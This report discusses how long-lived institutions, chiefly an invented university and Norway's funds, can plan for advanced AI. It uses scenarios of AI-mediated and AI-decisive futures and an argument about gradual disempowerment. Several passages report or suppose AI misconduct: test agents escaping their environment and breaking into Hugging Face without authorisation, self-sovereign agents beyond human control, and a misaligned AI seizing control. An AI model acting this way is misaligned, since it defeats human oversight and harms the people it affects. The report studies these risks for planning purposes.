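# How long-lived institutions can plan for advanced AI

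## Institutions that plan for decades, and what advanced AI changes

A long-lived institution is an organisation that is expected, by its members and under the law, to last for decades or longer, and that owes duties to people not yet born or not yet members. Examples include universities, pension funds, sovereign wealth funds (pools of money that a state invests), charitable foundations, churches, national libraries and many state bodies. They make promises further into the future than most firms do. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) makes their planning harder. Within the life of a single loan or pension, it could change conditions that planners never wrote down because nobody expected them to change.

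Wexcombe, an invented university with 18,000 students and an £800 million endowment, borrowed £200 million in 2026 for a science building and must repay it in 2066. If it hires a 30-year-old chemist in 2026, she may retire at 67 in 2063 and draw a pension until 2086. A firm in trouble can close a division, sell the buildings and give what remains to its shareholders. Wexcombe can close a department, but its graduates will still want someone to vouch for their degrees, its pensioners will still want their money, and many of its donors attached conditions to their gifts that apply after the donors die. It also decides slowly. Its council meets a few times a year, and changing its charter takes much longer than changing its budget.

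The duty to future members is the oddest of these features, and Norway states it most plainly. Tangen (2026), in *The Finance Speech*, describes the country's sovereign fund, which he runs, as a piggy bank for everyone, including "those who come after us". According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund in brief*, the state on average spends only the fund's expected real return, about 3 percent a year, so that people in the future benefit too. *On managing wealth*, a 2011 speech by Qvigstad, then a deputy governor of Norway's central bank, considers the objection that there is no need to save for later generations because they will probably be richer anyway, and answers that nobody can count on growth continuing at the same pace. AI strengthens both the objection and the answer, since it could make later generations far richer or leave them with little besides what earlier generations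 saved.

Institutions' plans tend to cover less time than their promises. *A practical guide to long-term planning*, by an adviser to British officials, describes a pattern common to climate policy, forestry and defence: an undated vision, a few targets 10 to 30 years off, firmer goals for the next few years, and a programme of work. Targets more than about 30 years away are rare. Even Forestry England mostly writes ten-year plans for its forests, some with a brief look 30 or 50 years ahead. The guide recommends aiming to be well placed in 30 years' time for whatever comes after. That seems sensible, but no plan would then cover the last ten years of Wexcombe's loan or any of the chemist's retirement.

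### Some terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. An AI that produced twenty years of medical advances in ten, and did the same in most other fields, would qualify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, such as a system that could replace Wexcombe's lawyers, registrar and chemistry lecturers. Definitions of AGI vary, and forecasts depend on which one is used. A narrower system that only did scientific research might also transform society, while AGI might not if governments tightly restricted its use.

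A forecast gives the probability of an event at a given date, such as a 20 percent chance that fewer than 10,000 students will enrol at Wexcombe in 2040. A scenario is a consistent account of how one possible future comes about. Planners use scenarios to test a plan, not to predict the future. In one scenario, employers stop asking for degrees in the early 2030s, enrolment halves, and Wexcombe relies on research contracts and its endowment.

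Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to make better decisions now. Wexcombe's council would be practising it if it spent two days a year working out how each of four scenarios would affect the loan. The practical guide separates exploratory tools, which widen the range of futures people consider, from forecasting tools, which produce likelihoods that someone can check later.

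Planners need both because they face deep uncertainty, meaning that informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the value of outcomes. Two economists might disagree about how likely AI is to cut graduate wages, which theory of the labour market to use to predict this, and whether lower wages for graduates would be bad.

### What long-range plans take for granted

Ordinary long-range planning projects recent trends into the future. Wexcombe's finance office, for example, takes fifteen years of enrolments, fees, salaries and investment returns, smooths them and extends the trends. This method usually works. It also uses figures that already exist and that lenders and auditors can check, and council members who disagree about the future can at least agree about what has already happened.

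Forecasts can also be badly wrong over 15 years. In 2010 the managers of Norway's fund expected global shares to return 7 percent a year. Over the following 15 years, Tangen reports, shares returned 11 percent a year in dollars and 14 percent in kroner, because the krone weakened. At those rounded rates, 100 kroner would have grown to about 714, compared with the expected 276. Tangen attributes the result largely to luck and calls the last 30 years abnormally good for investors. A finance office that now treats 14 percent as normal would overestimate future returns, with more money at stake.

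Two more cautionary cases come from Norwegian oil. In 1958 Norway's geological survey told the foreign ministry that it could disregard the possibility of oil on the Norwegian continental shelf, but the oil boom began about ten years later. In 1983 a committee under the former central bank governor Hermod Skånland judged from prevailing attitudes that politicians would never leave hundreds of billions invested abroad while needs at home went unmet. Qvigstad notes that this was right for the first 25 years of Norwegian oil, when the state spent all the revenue. Then the state began to save. A pattern that has held for 25 years can therefore still be a poor basis for taking out a 40-year loan.

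A trend line doesn't show the conditions that kept the trend going. For long-lived institutions, the most important of these is probably that people can earn wages from their work. Students borrow against future pay, workers and employers put a share of pay into pensions, and governments tax it. Qvigstad estimated in 2011 that Norway's present and future labour was worth more than ten times its oil and its oil fund combined, and that the fund would last three years if tax revenue disappeared. If AI came to do most work for less than a person needs to live on, total output could rise while the wages that support these loans, pensions and taxes fell.

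Another condition is that expertise is scarce. People pay Wexcombe because knowledge takes years to acquire and because employers accept its degrees as evidence of that knowledge. Part of a degree's value comes from law, though. The encyclopedia entry *Universities* describes how Napoleon's system in France made state diplomas the way into particular professions. A law degree might therefore keep its price for years after AI could give anyone good legal advice, provided the courts kept admitting only qualified lawyers, but the price could fall quickly once they stopped.

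Plans also assume that markets and law persist. Wexcombe's endowment is worth £800 million only if buyers exist for its shares and courts enforce its ownership of them. Some planners put a number on such assumptions. The British government discounts future benefits at 3.5 percent a year, and *A practical guide to long-term planning* attributes 2 points of that rate to people being richer later, 1 point to catastrophes (or windfalls) that would cancel the benefit, and half a point to simple preference for the present. At that rate, a £1 benefit 30 years away counts for about 36 pence today. Three of the 3.5 points are guesses about economic growth and catastrophe, which are among the things transformative AI would be most likely to alter.

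Slow governance is safe when the world changes slowly enough for a committee to notice, argue and respond. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, March 2026) argues that AI capability is advancing faster than any institutional process can describe, let alone regulate. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Wallsten makes it while proposing a new research institution, but one of his examples is hard to dismiss. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic, citing competitive pressure, removed an unconditional commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules. The commitment was not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards. The policy was less than two and a half years old, and a university can take longer than that to design and open a building.

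### Norway's State Reserve Fund

In 1904, long before Norway created its present fund, its parliament, the Storting, voted to set aside money in a State Reserve Fund for use in war or national disaster. The state borrowed 10 million kroner for the fund at first, then increased the total to 50 million in the spring of 1905, the year Norway left its union with Sweden. It then withdrew about 10 million, mostly to cover that year's extraordinary costs. The remaining 40 million equalled about a third of the state's annual running expenses in 1910–11. Norway paid roughly a quarter of a percentage point more on its loans than the fund earned, and a parliamentary committee accepted the loss as an insurance premium.

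The rules of 1905 required the managers to keep at least half of the money in "first-class" foreign securities, such as British, French and German government bonds. Tangen compares the standing of those bonds at the time with that of US Treasury bonds today. In 1911 the Storting voted 91 to 28 to write the fund into the constitution, because a simple majority could repeal any ordinary law, even one that required a two-thirds vote for its own repeal, whereas a constitutional amendment needed two thirds and an intervening election. The minority on the committee also wanted the fund, but pointed out that no other country had found it necessary to put one in its constitution.

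Then the First World War came, and the French and German bonds collapsed. The fund's books still showed 40 million kroner because the state recorded the bonds at their purchase price. In 1923 the finance ministry reported that German and French bonds bought for about 19.7 million were worth barely more than 1.13 million, which left the whole fund at about 22 million. The state had also borrowed heavily from the fund. It had never voted to spend any of the money on the emergency, although a general European war was surely the sort of danger the founders had in mind. In June 1925 the Storting unanimously repealed the constitutional article and wound up the fund soon afterwards.

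Qvigstad blames high inflation after the war for halving the fund's real value, while the ministry's figures suggest that the bonds were the cause. The explanations overlap because inflation abroad, especially in Germany, was a major reason that bonds payable in foreign currency lost their value. The ministry also counted in 1923 kroner, which bought much less than 1911 kroner, so the real loss was probably more than half.

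The fund was meant to insure Norway against a great war, but it held the debts of countries that would fight in one, so a war that made Norway need the money would also destroy the fund. Bad luck doesn't fully explain this flaw, though calling the investment foolish would be hindsight, since hardly anyone in 1905 could have named a safer one. The constitution protected the fund from a majority that wanted to spend it, but it did not protect the value of the bonds, and private citizens probably could not have challenged the bookkeeping in court. A reserve against upheaval from AI must likewise hold its value in the particular future in which the institution would need it.

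### How long institutions last

Universities have a reputation for permanence, and a well-known count supports it. According to Higher Education Strategy Associates' *Uniquely Universal*, Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, noted that of 75 Western institutions founded before 1520 and still intact, 60 were universities. But the count can't be used to estimate an institution's odds of surviving, because it leaves out those that didn't survive.

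The record looks worse when closed universities are counted. Europe had 143 active universities in 1790, according to *Universities*. Of the 35 in Germany in 1789, 18 disappeared during the Revolutionary period. France's revolutionary governments abolished the medieval colleges and faculties between December 1789 and February 1795. Spain closed some of its old universities between 1807 and 1845 and ended up with ten. In the United States, historians long repeated an estimate that only one in five colleges founded before the Civil War survived, though some later disputed it.

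The European closures were clustered and followed a change of political order. This pattern matters more to a planner than the average closure rate. A rector in 1780 who projected forward from the previous three centuries would have seen little cause for alarm. He would have assumed that law and the state would stay the same, and his projection would have failed when both changed together. If transformative AI poses a similar threat, an average annual closure rate from quiet decades is a poor guide to the risk.

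It is also hard to say when an institution has ceased to exist. Manchester University's *18th Century German Universities* records that the authorities closed the university at Frankfurt an der Oder in 1811 and moved what remained of it to Breslau, yet *Universities* lists Breslau in 1811 as a new foundation. Modena had a place of higher study in 1175, lost it in 1338 and got it back in 1682. Whether such cases count as survival depends on what people wanted to preserve. Wexcombe could keep its name but break its pension promises, or it could lose its name in a merger and still have every promise honoured.

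Money doesn't reliably help. Tangen claims that no country has ever held on to a large financial fortune over time, and cites imperial Spain, which spent its American wealth on wars and foreign creditors, and Britain, which sold much of its foreign holdings to pay for the First World War. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such fortunes survive. The British case may not even be a failure, because a fortune spent on a war that a country has to fight has arguably served its purpose, unlike the State Reserve Fund.

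Newer bodies that study AI have also been short-lived. Wallsten notes that Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and that the US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in under two years. He concludes that a body meant to study AI governance over decades needs an endowment that its funders cannot take back. That would protect it if a university or a president changed course. Norway's experience suggests that such an endowment would not be enough, since the Reserve Fund had stronger legal protection than any charity can get and still lost half its value.

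### The order of the work

If neither a safe asset nor a safe legal form is enough on its own, the institution has to plan, and the order of the steps matters. Wexcombe would start by separating the possible AI futures, mainly by whether people and their institutions can still decide what happens and reverse it, or whether AI systems, or the few people who control them, make decisions that can't be reversed. A bigger pension reserve, for example, is useful if courts and markets still work but may be worthless if they don't.

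The council next lists the university's promises and the assumptions behind each one, because news about AI matters to Wexcombe only where it affects a commitment. The council can then use forecasts of when AI might reach a given level. Those forecasts vary widely, so it also needs scenarios, and it can compare possible actions by how they turn out in each one. Decisions about the endowment follow from the actions, since most protection costs money. The rules that bind later councils also follow from the actions, including rules on which tasks to hand to AI and which skills the staff must keep. Finally, the council rehearses the plan and decides in advance which events will require it to reconsider. It should expect to repeat these steps, perhaps before the science building has opened.

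## Futures where people still decide, and futures where AI decides

In an AI-mediated future, AI does much of the work, gives much of the advice and handles much of the negotiation between people, but people and their institutions can still decide what happens and reverse it. In an AI-decisive future, AI systems, or the few people who control them, decide outcomes that other institutions cannot reverse. The AI might be equally capable in both. An AI that teaches chemistry, marks the exams and negotiates Wexcombe's electricity contract could belong to either future, depending on whether anyone could still remove it.

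These are working definitions, since the field has no standard pair of terms. The closest published distinction is between handing off trust and handing off decisions, in *Types of handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. People hand off trust when they rely on an AI not to do them serious harm, even though it could. They hand off decisions when the AI chooses for itself, or when a person is formally in charge but approves whatever the AI recommends. The draft gives the example of a charity hiring a chief executive. The board might be sure that a candidate would never lie to it or resist dismissal, and still not hire her because her attitude to risk differs from its own.

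One reader objected that "trust handoff" is too vague for anyone to tell when it has happened. A company's employees could destroy the company if they all decided to, yet nobody says its shareholders have handed over trust. The drafters liked the analogy and admitted that it left them somewhat dissatisfied with their own terms.

Dean Ball, now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, drew a different line in an earlier essay, *How I Approach AI Policy*. He separated "really good" language models, which existing laws and institutions could absorb with effort, from later systems that might force people to rethink almost every institution. His distinction is about capability, but control probably matters more to a planner. Wexcombe would find it hard to adjust to a very capable AI that a court can switch off, but it might have no choices at all under a government that nobody can remove, even if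 that government's AI were weaker.

### A test and five cases

People still decide if a board, a court or an electorate could reverse a standing arrangement, such as who runs admissions. They need not be able to undo every single act. A council can't undo the demolition of a library, but it can still decide what to put on the site. To reverse an arrangement, a body has to know what is happening, give an order that others obey, and find someone else able to do the work. It also has to do this in time. Modena lost its place of higher study in 1338 and got it back 344 years later, too late to help the students of 1338.

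Suppose that AI advisers write all of Wexcombe's board papers. The council can vote against any proposal, so this looks like an AI-mediated future, but the AI may be making the decisions in practice. The AI Futures Project's draft describes a fictional committee that formally commands a superintelligent AI but has stopped objecting because the AI won every previous argument. Some experimental evidence suggests that ordinary people behave similarly. *Cognitive Surrender and Cogent Engineering* reports that participants in a study by Shaw and Nave left the decision to an AI 93 percent of the time when it was accurate and 80 percent of the time when it was faulty. This account is second-hand, and trustees with legal duties might take more care, but it suggests that the council's vote could be a weak check on faulty advice.

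A reader of *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* commented that people who only review proposals gradually lose the ability to produce them, and don't notice the loss. The arrangement therefore passes the test only while someone at Wexcombe could still write a competent paper on the pension deficit without AI and the council would know when to ask for one.

The answer is less clear if one supplier runs every university's teaching. Wexcombe's council could not reverse this alone. If all universities had dismissed their lecturers, there would be nobody to hire, and a school-leaver needs seven or eight years to earn a doctorate. A court or a parliament could still break up the supplier or force it to license its system to rivals. For the country this remains an AI-mediated future, though slow and expensive to reverse. Wexcombe's protection would come from voters and judges, not from its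 own charter, and would weaken if the supplier also advised the judges.

A state that uses AI to seize power may not need the soldiers, police and clerks who sometimes refuse to obey in an ordinary coup. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, warns that a country that automates its military and executive branch without strengthening the checks on them could give its leaders so much power that its people never regain their freedom. If machines did the policing, a court could still rule against the government, but nobody would enforce the ruling. That country's future would be AI-decisive, even if the rest of the world stayed AI-mediated and might one day intervene.

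The hardest case is an aligned superintelligence that governs well. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person at almost everything, and an aligned one does what people want or what is good for them. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) understands the essayist Scott Alexander to favour building one, making sure it is fully aligned, and then asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Everyone might be healthier and richer as a result. This is still an AI-decisive future under the reversal test, which concerns who can change the arrangement, not whether people are happy with it.

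In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian text of a New York Times column, Klein illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Americans can press a red button that makes them richer than ever but makes China the dominant superpower, and they can never take back the power they gave up. Klein sees what technologists call utopia as a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

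The handover might not be permanent. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that the AIs might return decisions to people, for example if they concluded that people had been wrong to give them up without broader agreement. But an electorate can't reverse the handover itself if it needs the ruler's consent. If the superintelligence would step down after a vote, the arrangement would pass the test. However, people might not find out whether it would until they held the vote, just as the charity's board might not discover that it can't dismiss its chief executive until it tries.

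The last case, in which a misaligned AI takes control, is clearly a future where AI decides. Its goals conflict with what people want, so it has no reason to let a board, a court or an electorate overrule it, and Wexcombe might not survive for long.

### Rule by AI and rule through AI

An AI-decisive future can mean rule by AI itself or rule by a few people through AI. Universities, churches and foundations have long experience with human rulers they could not remove. Such rulers grow old, quarrel, want prestige and sometimes endow colleges. They may also keep ordinary law in force for everyone else, since courts that settle lease disputes do not threaten them. Under rule by AI, an institution's prospects would depend on the AI's goals, which might or might not include honouring old promises.

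AI could also hold power without any single system being in charge. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay in which Ball considers "self-sovereign" agents that operate beyond human control, earn money and buy their own computing power. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, he imagines companies that run with few or no people, prefer to deal with companies like themselves and, wherever the law allows, outcompete firms that still employ people. A court might then struggle to find anyone to give an order to.

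Efforts to keep AI from ruling people could let a few people use AI to rule everyone else. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* makes this complaint about a lecture by Ball. By its account, he suggested restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. This is a critic's summary, and Ball might put his proposal differently. Still, the trade-off is real, because the fewer people who can build a dangerous AI, the more power those people have over everyone else.

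Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, thinks that a small group is unlikely to dominate the world, because power is spread across complex structures that resist overthrow. He also notes that no country took over the world with nuclear weapons in the 1940s, although they could have enabled a form of global control. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because nuclear weapons can't collect taxes or police streets. A would-be world ruler in 1946 still needed millions of willing people to do that work, and AI might remove that need.

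### Who expects which future

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something close to an AI-mediated future. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they class AI with electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate species. They mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

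A council could accept the recommendation but doubt the prediction, since control is worth insisting on even if it turns out to be hard to keep. A "normal" technology can also bring major change. If Wexcombe planned for AI to matter as much as electricity did, it would already be planning for more change than its finance office's trend lines allow for.

*Machine god metaphors eat your brain* is similarly sceptical of futures in which a godlike AI becomes humanity's master or servant. Its author treats AI as a "social and cultural technology", an approach he helped develop. He wants this approach to compete with other views rather than replace them, because he thinks nobody has shown much ability to predict this technology.

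Others expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems until they far surpass people. An AI-decisive future could then arrive within one council member's term of office. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194*, an issue of his newsletter thezvi, that many people shortened their forecasts in late 2026 after a report on how fast AI was accelerating AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster behind the scenario AI 2027, now expected an explosion in 2027 as his baseline. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months".

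Mowshowitz takes these warnings seriously but thinks that people revised their forecasts too far. He advises readers to be ready both for the world to go crazy in 2027 and for things to look mostly normal in 2029. This advice suits a university well, because the payments on Wexcombe's science building will be due in 2029 whether or not anything dramatic has happened.

An intelligence explosion might begin with a human decision. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic expects a choice between 2027 and 2030 about whether to let AI recursively improve itself, and calls that step "the ultimate risk". People would still be deciding at that point, but very few of them, and Wexcombe would have no say.

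Both sides can find support in an incident in July 2026. Test agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which nobody had authorised them to do. OpenAI then paused parts of its development, so people could still stop the work. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported.

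Casper distrusts the idea of a decisive moment. If AI becomes transformative and humanity survives, he argues, either one coalition monopolises it or it spreads, as powerful technologies usually have. Once it spreads, some developers will be malicious or reckless. An AI that reliably obeys its operators doesn't help when the operators are the problem, just as reliable nuclear weapons don't prevent nuclear war. Institutions would then have to keep working on safety indefinitely.

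A reader replied that the task might last a few decades at most, because by then systems much smarter than people would have changed the institutions themselves and solved most of the coordination problems that now look permanent. Casper said a central disagreement here was whether normal human institutions will inevitably lose control in the end, or should. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, agreed that good institutions are necessary but objected that technical alignment is necessary too, because without it more and more people will be able to build powerful AIs that don't care whether humans live.

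The case for many small adjustments holds even if AI progresses quickly. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, takes seriously the possibility that AI could start to improve itself within one or two years. His title comes from a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann about surviving nuclear weapons. Watney wants institutions that can adapt quickly and keep their options open, so that mistakes are "fixable, not permanent".

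One of his reasons is that expert advice keeps changing. Two or three years earlier, AI safety researchers mostly wanted developers to include alignment research in the text that models learn from, so that the models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because it can teach models how to evade safeguards. A law requiring the earlier practice would now be doing harm.

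Watney also admits that the nuclear precedent is uncomfortable, because governments took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric tests and he expects AI to allow far less time. His argument is best read as advice on how to keep the future AI-mediated, since it gives little reason to expect that outcome if institutions don't follow the advice.

### The dispute over handover

AI companies began to argue publicly about these questions in the autumn of 2026. In October, OpenAI executive Dean Ball told an audience at Harvard that the industry had reached a "silent consensus" that AI would replace people as the driving force in society. He said people accepted this because they thought it was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In November, he published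 a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his personal view.

Critics call the belief that people should entrust their future to AI "handoverism". Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, the writer Teslo met an employee of a large AI lab who said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. She asks what democracy would mean then, and at what point most of humanity would consent to such rule. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. Williams mentions no survey supporting that figure, so planners shouldn't rely on it.

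In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that, according to unnamed sources, some Anthropic employees believed humanity would and often should hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to letting cars drive themselves, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive far less once the evidence shows that a car drives more safely than a person. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had both publicly defended human control.

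The comparison with self-driving cars supports handing over a task but does little to support handing over government. If the cars began to kill people, a parliament could take them off the road, but nobody could remove a ruler that had made itself permanent.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his reply, in which he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised faster and better decisions. He also accused his critics of confusing government by AI with AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug from start to finish. He had mixed views on such automation and said that limits on using AI to build new AI might be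 necessary. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* adds that he dismissed some rivals' talk of human agency as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" by companies that sell much the same automation.

Williams doesn't believe the denial and thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, thinks the denial fits Amodei's other public statements. Outsiders can't know what Amodei privately believes, and for Wexcombe it may not matter much. His distinction between governing and doing tasks is close to the one between AI-decisive and AI-mediated futures, but delegating many tasks can amount to delegating government. Mills notes that Amodei has also said people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that fully autonomous weapons may eventually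 be necessary to defend democracies. A government that delegated enough medicine, policing and defence in this way might have little left to govern.

Mowshowitz complains that no lab has a workable plan for avoiding a handover of control to AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, proposes to keep people in control by using AI to monitor other AI and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz replies that even this would need a cap on the pace of progress, which nobody knows how to set. He thinks every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

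In a draft, the AI Futures Project predicts that most people in charge of powerful AI programmes will trust the AI too early, while it is still dangerous, and hand over decisions too late, long after the point when human approval only causes delay. Most company leaders say in public that people should keep deciding. The harder disagreement is about whether anyone knows how to arrange that.

### How one future could turn into the other

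Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any coup, sudden leap in capability or conspiracy among AIs. If they are right, an AI-mediated future could become AI-decisive without a date on which it happened. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
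2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought to function.
3. If AI replaces the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
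5. The systems affect one another. A company that AI makes rich can lobby for laws that make it richer.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually perhaps unable to stay alive.

Much of the argument depends on the second premise. Kulveit and colleagues point out that American consumers account for about 70 percent of their country's spending, and that workers' pay has made up about 60 percent of its output for more than a century. People mostly have money to spend because others need their work. A government funded by income tax needs a healthy and educated population, which is one reason it pays for places like Wexcombe. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to pay for them or to listen to its citizens.

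Competition pushes firms to reduce human oversight, because those that insist on close oversight lose business to those that don't. AI can also be copied, while a person takes years to train. One of the mechanisms Kulveit and colleagues describe directly affects universities, because it leads people to stop investing in skills they expect AI to have, even before AI has them. Eighteen-year-olds might turn away from Wexcombe's accounting degree in 2030 because they expect AI to do accountants' work by 2035. With fewer new accountants, employers would then need AI more.

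Disempowerment could be mild or severe. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer through investments or state payments while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities in a wealthy economy, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Wexcombe's endowment might do very well under relative disempowerment, so its annual report would be a poor source of warning signs.

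Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, applies the argument to public institutions. In this account, they focus on visible crises, treat human deliberation as a harmful delay and delegate more to AI. Their staff then lose the expertise to challenge it, which makes further delegation look more sensible. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. These numbers come from one author's model in a workshop paper, not from observation of any institution, so planners shouldn't treat them as predicted dates. The loop itself is plausible, and part of it is familiar from organisations that have outsourced their computing departments.

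*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a response to Sahoo, raises a good objection. It doubts that civilisation is still organised around human flourishing. If it isn't, the decline may have begun long before AI. This also challenges the first premise of Kulveit and colleagues. But they claim only that social systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and a system that serves people badly can still come to serve them worse.

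A harder objection to the second premise is that retired people do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote and own property. Votes and ownership might be enough to protect everyone else too. But pensioners have always lived among workers who expected to retire one day and wanted the same protection. No rich country has ever run without human labour, so we can't tell from history which explanation is right.

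Laws could also make the third premise false. Ball's argument that companies without people will win applies only where the law lets them compete, and licensing rules have protected lawyers and doctors for generations. Kulveit and colleagues would cite their fifth premise in reply, because companies that profit from automation will try to change such laws. Ball expects capital to prevail if it conflicts with the nation state.

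Another hope is that well-aligned AI would help people notice the problem and coordinate against it, but Mowshowitz is unconvinced. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers learn to align each AI with its user, because people would voluntarily keep giving AIs more power. The difficulty may be that an AI that faithfully serves a company will help that company beat its competitors.

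The final premise, that the losses become permanent, is probably the weakest, because people have often won back influence they had lost. But in every past case the rulers still needed human workers and soldiers, so people had something to withhold. The argument therefore describes a serious possibility, without much direct evidence for or against it. Wexcombe can't rely on applying the reversal test once, because the council might pass in 2028 and fail in 2038 with the same charter and voting rules.

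### What each future asks of a plan

In an AI-mediated future, Wexcombe can keep responding as things change, so its plan should protect its ability to respond. In an AI-decisive future, most of its useful work comes before anyone takes control, and what it can do afterwards depends on who rules. The measures below are at least possible, though some people doubt that an institution can plan for such a future at all. The last column gives the conditions under which each measure would fail.

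| Future | What the plan needs | What Wexcombe could do | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-mediated | Adaptation | Review courses, fees and staffing more often as AI takes on more tasks | AI changes faster than the council can act |
| AI-mediated | Skills | Keep people who can teach, audit and write board papers without AI | Staff lose practice and nobody notices |
| AI-mediated | Bargaining power | Buy AI services jointly with other universities and keep the right to leave a supplier | Every supplier depends on the same AI company |
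| AI-decisive | Early influence | Press for checks on AI companies and automated policing while lawmakers can still impose them | Wexcombe speaks up after control has passed |
| AI-decisive | Survival | Keep records and essential assets in several places and under several legal systems | The new ruler controls all of them, or people do not survive |
| AI-decisive | Legal standing | Keep its charter, property titles and promises clear enough for a new ruler to recognise | The ruler has no interest in honouring earlier law |

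## Listing the institution's commitments and the assumptions behind them

Wexcombe's council can't choose between measures such as joint purchasing and spare copies of its records until it knows what it wants to protect, so it first writes down what the university is for. It then lists everything the university has promised to do, how long each promise lasts, what it would take to get out of it, and what has to be true about AI for Wexcombe to keep it.

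### Purpose and means

*A practical guide to long-term planning* says that a broadly agreed vision should come before any target. It reports that civil servants said they couldn't do long-term work because ministers had never set long-term goals. Forestry England does have a long-term goal: forests that are "resilient, sustainable and highly valued" and that provide benefits such as carbon storage, wildlife habitat and timber. The goal describes the forests but doesn't specify who plants and fells the trees, so it would still make sense if robots did all the work.

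Suppose Wexcombe's mission statement promises outstanding lectures, seminars and laboratory classes. These are mostly means to a purpose, which might be to help people understand difficult subjects, to add to knowledge, and to vouch honestly for what its graduates know. The council can test each activity by imagining that AI did it better and more cheaply. If members would happily let AI take over marking, then marking is a means. An activity is probably part of the purpose if they would feel that the university had lost something by handing it over, even though students learned just as much.

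Teaching by people is the hardest case. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note from two Vatican departments on artificial and human intelligence, argues that a teacher's physical presence creates a relationship with students that AI cannot replicate. On this view, a university that replaced its lecturers with AI would have abandoned part of its purpose, however well its students did in exams. A university that has always taught online might disagree. Wexcombe needs to decide early whether human lecturers are something it has promised or just its current way of keeping a promise.

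### Wexcombe's list

Wexcombe spends £500 million a year. Tuition brings in £300 million, grants and other income £120 million, and the endowment £80 million, which is 4 percent of its £2 billion value. The council can use £800 million of the endowment as it chooses, and donors restricted the other £1.2 billion to particular professorships, scholarships and collections. Wexcombe has a 40-year loan of £300 million, with £200 million for the science building and £100 million for student housing. It also plans a separate £200 million teaching building but has not signed a contract.

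Each commitment depends on many assumptions. The table gives an ordinary one for comparison and then the one most exposed to AI.

| Commitment | Lasts until | Cost of leaving early | Ordinary assumption | Assumption most exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the 18,000 enrolled students | About 2030 for most | Refunds, and finding them places elsewhere | Enough lecturers stay | Employers will still value these degrees when the students graduate |
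| Repay the £300 million loan | 2066 | Whatever the lender charges for early repayment | Costs rise no faster than fees | Enough people will still pay to study at Wexcombe |
| Pay staff pensions | At least 2086 | Wexcombe can stop making new promises but must keep old ones | Investments outpace inflation | Wexcombe will have enough income to cover a shortfall |
| Employ permanent academic staff | Up to 2063 | Redundancy pay, and skills that take years to rebuild | Students keep choosing the same subjects | Teaching and research will still need this many people |
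| Use £1.2 billion as donors asked | No end date | Permission from a court or regulator | The investments keep their value | The work that donors named, such as training translators, will still exist |
| Finish funded research | About 2030 | Returning grants and losing funders' trust | Costs stay within the grant | No AI will answer the question first |
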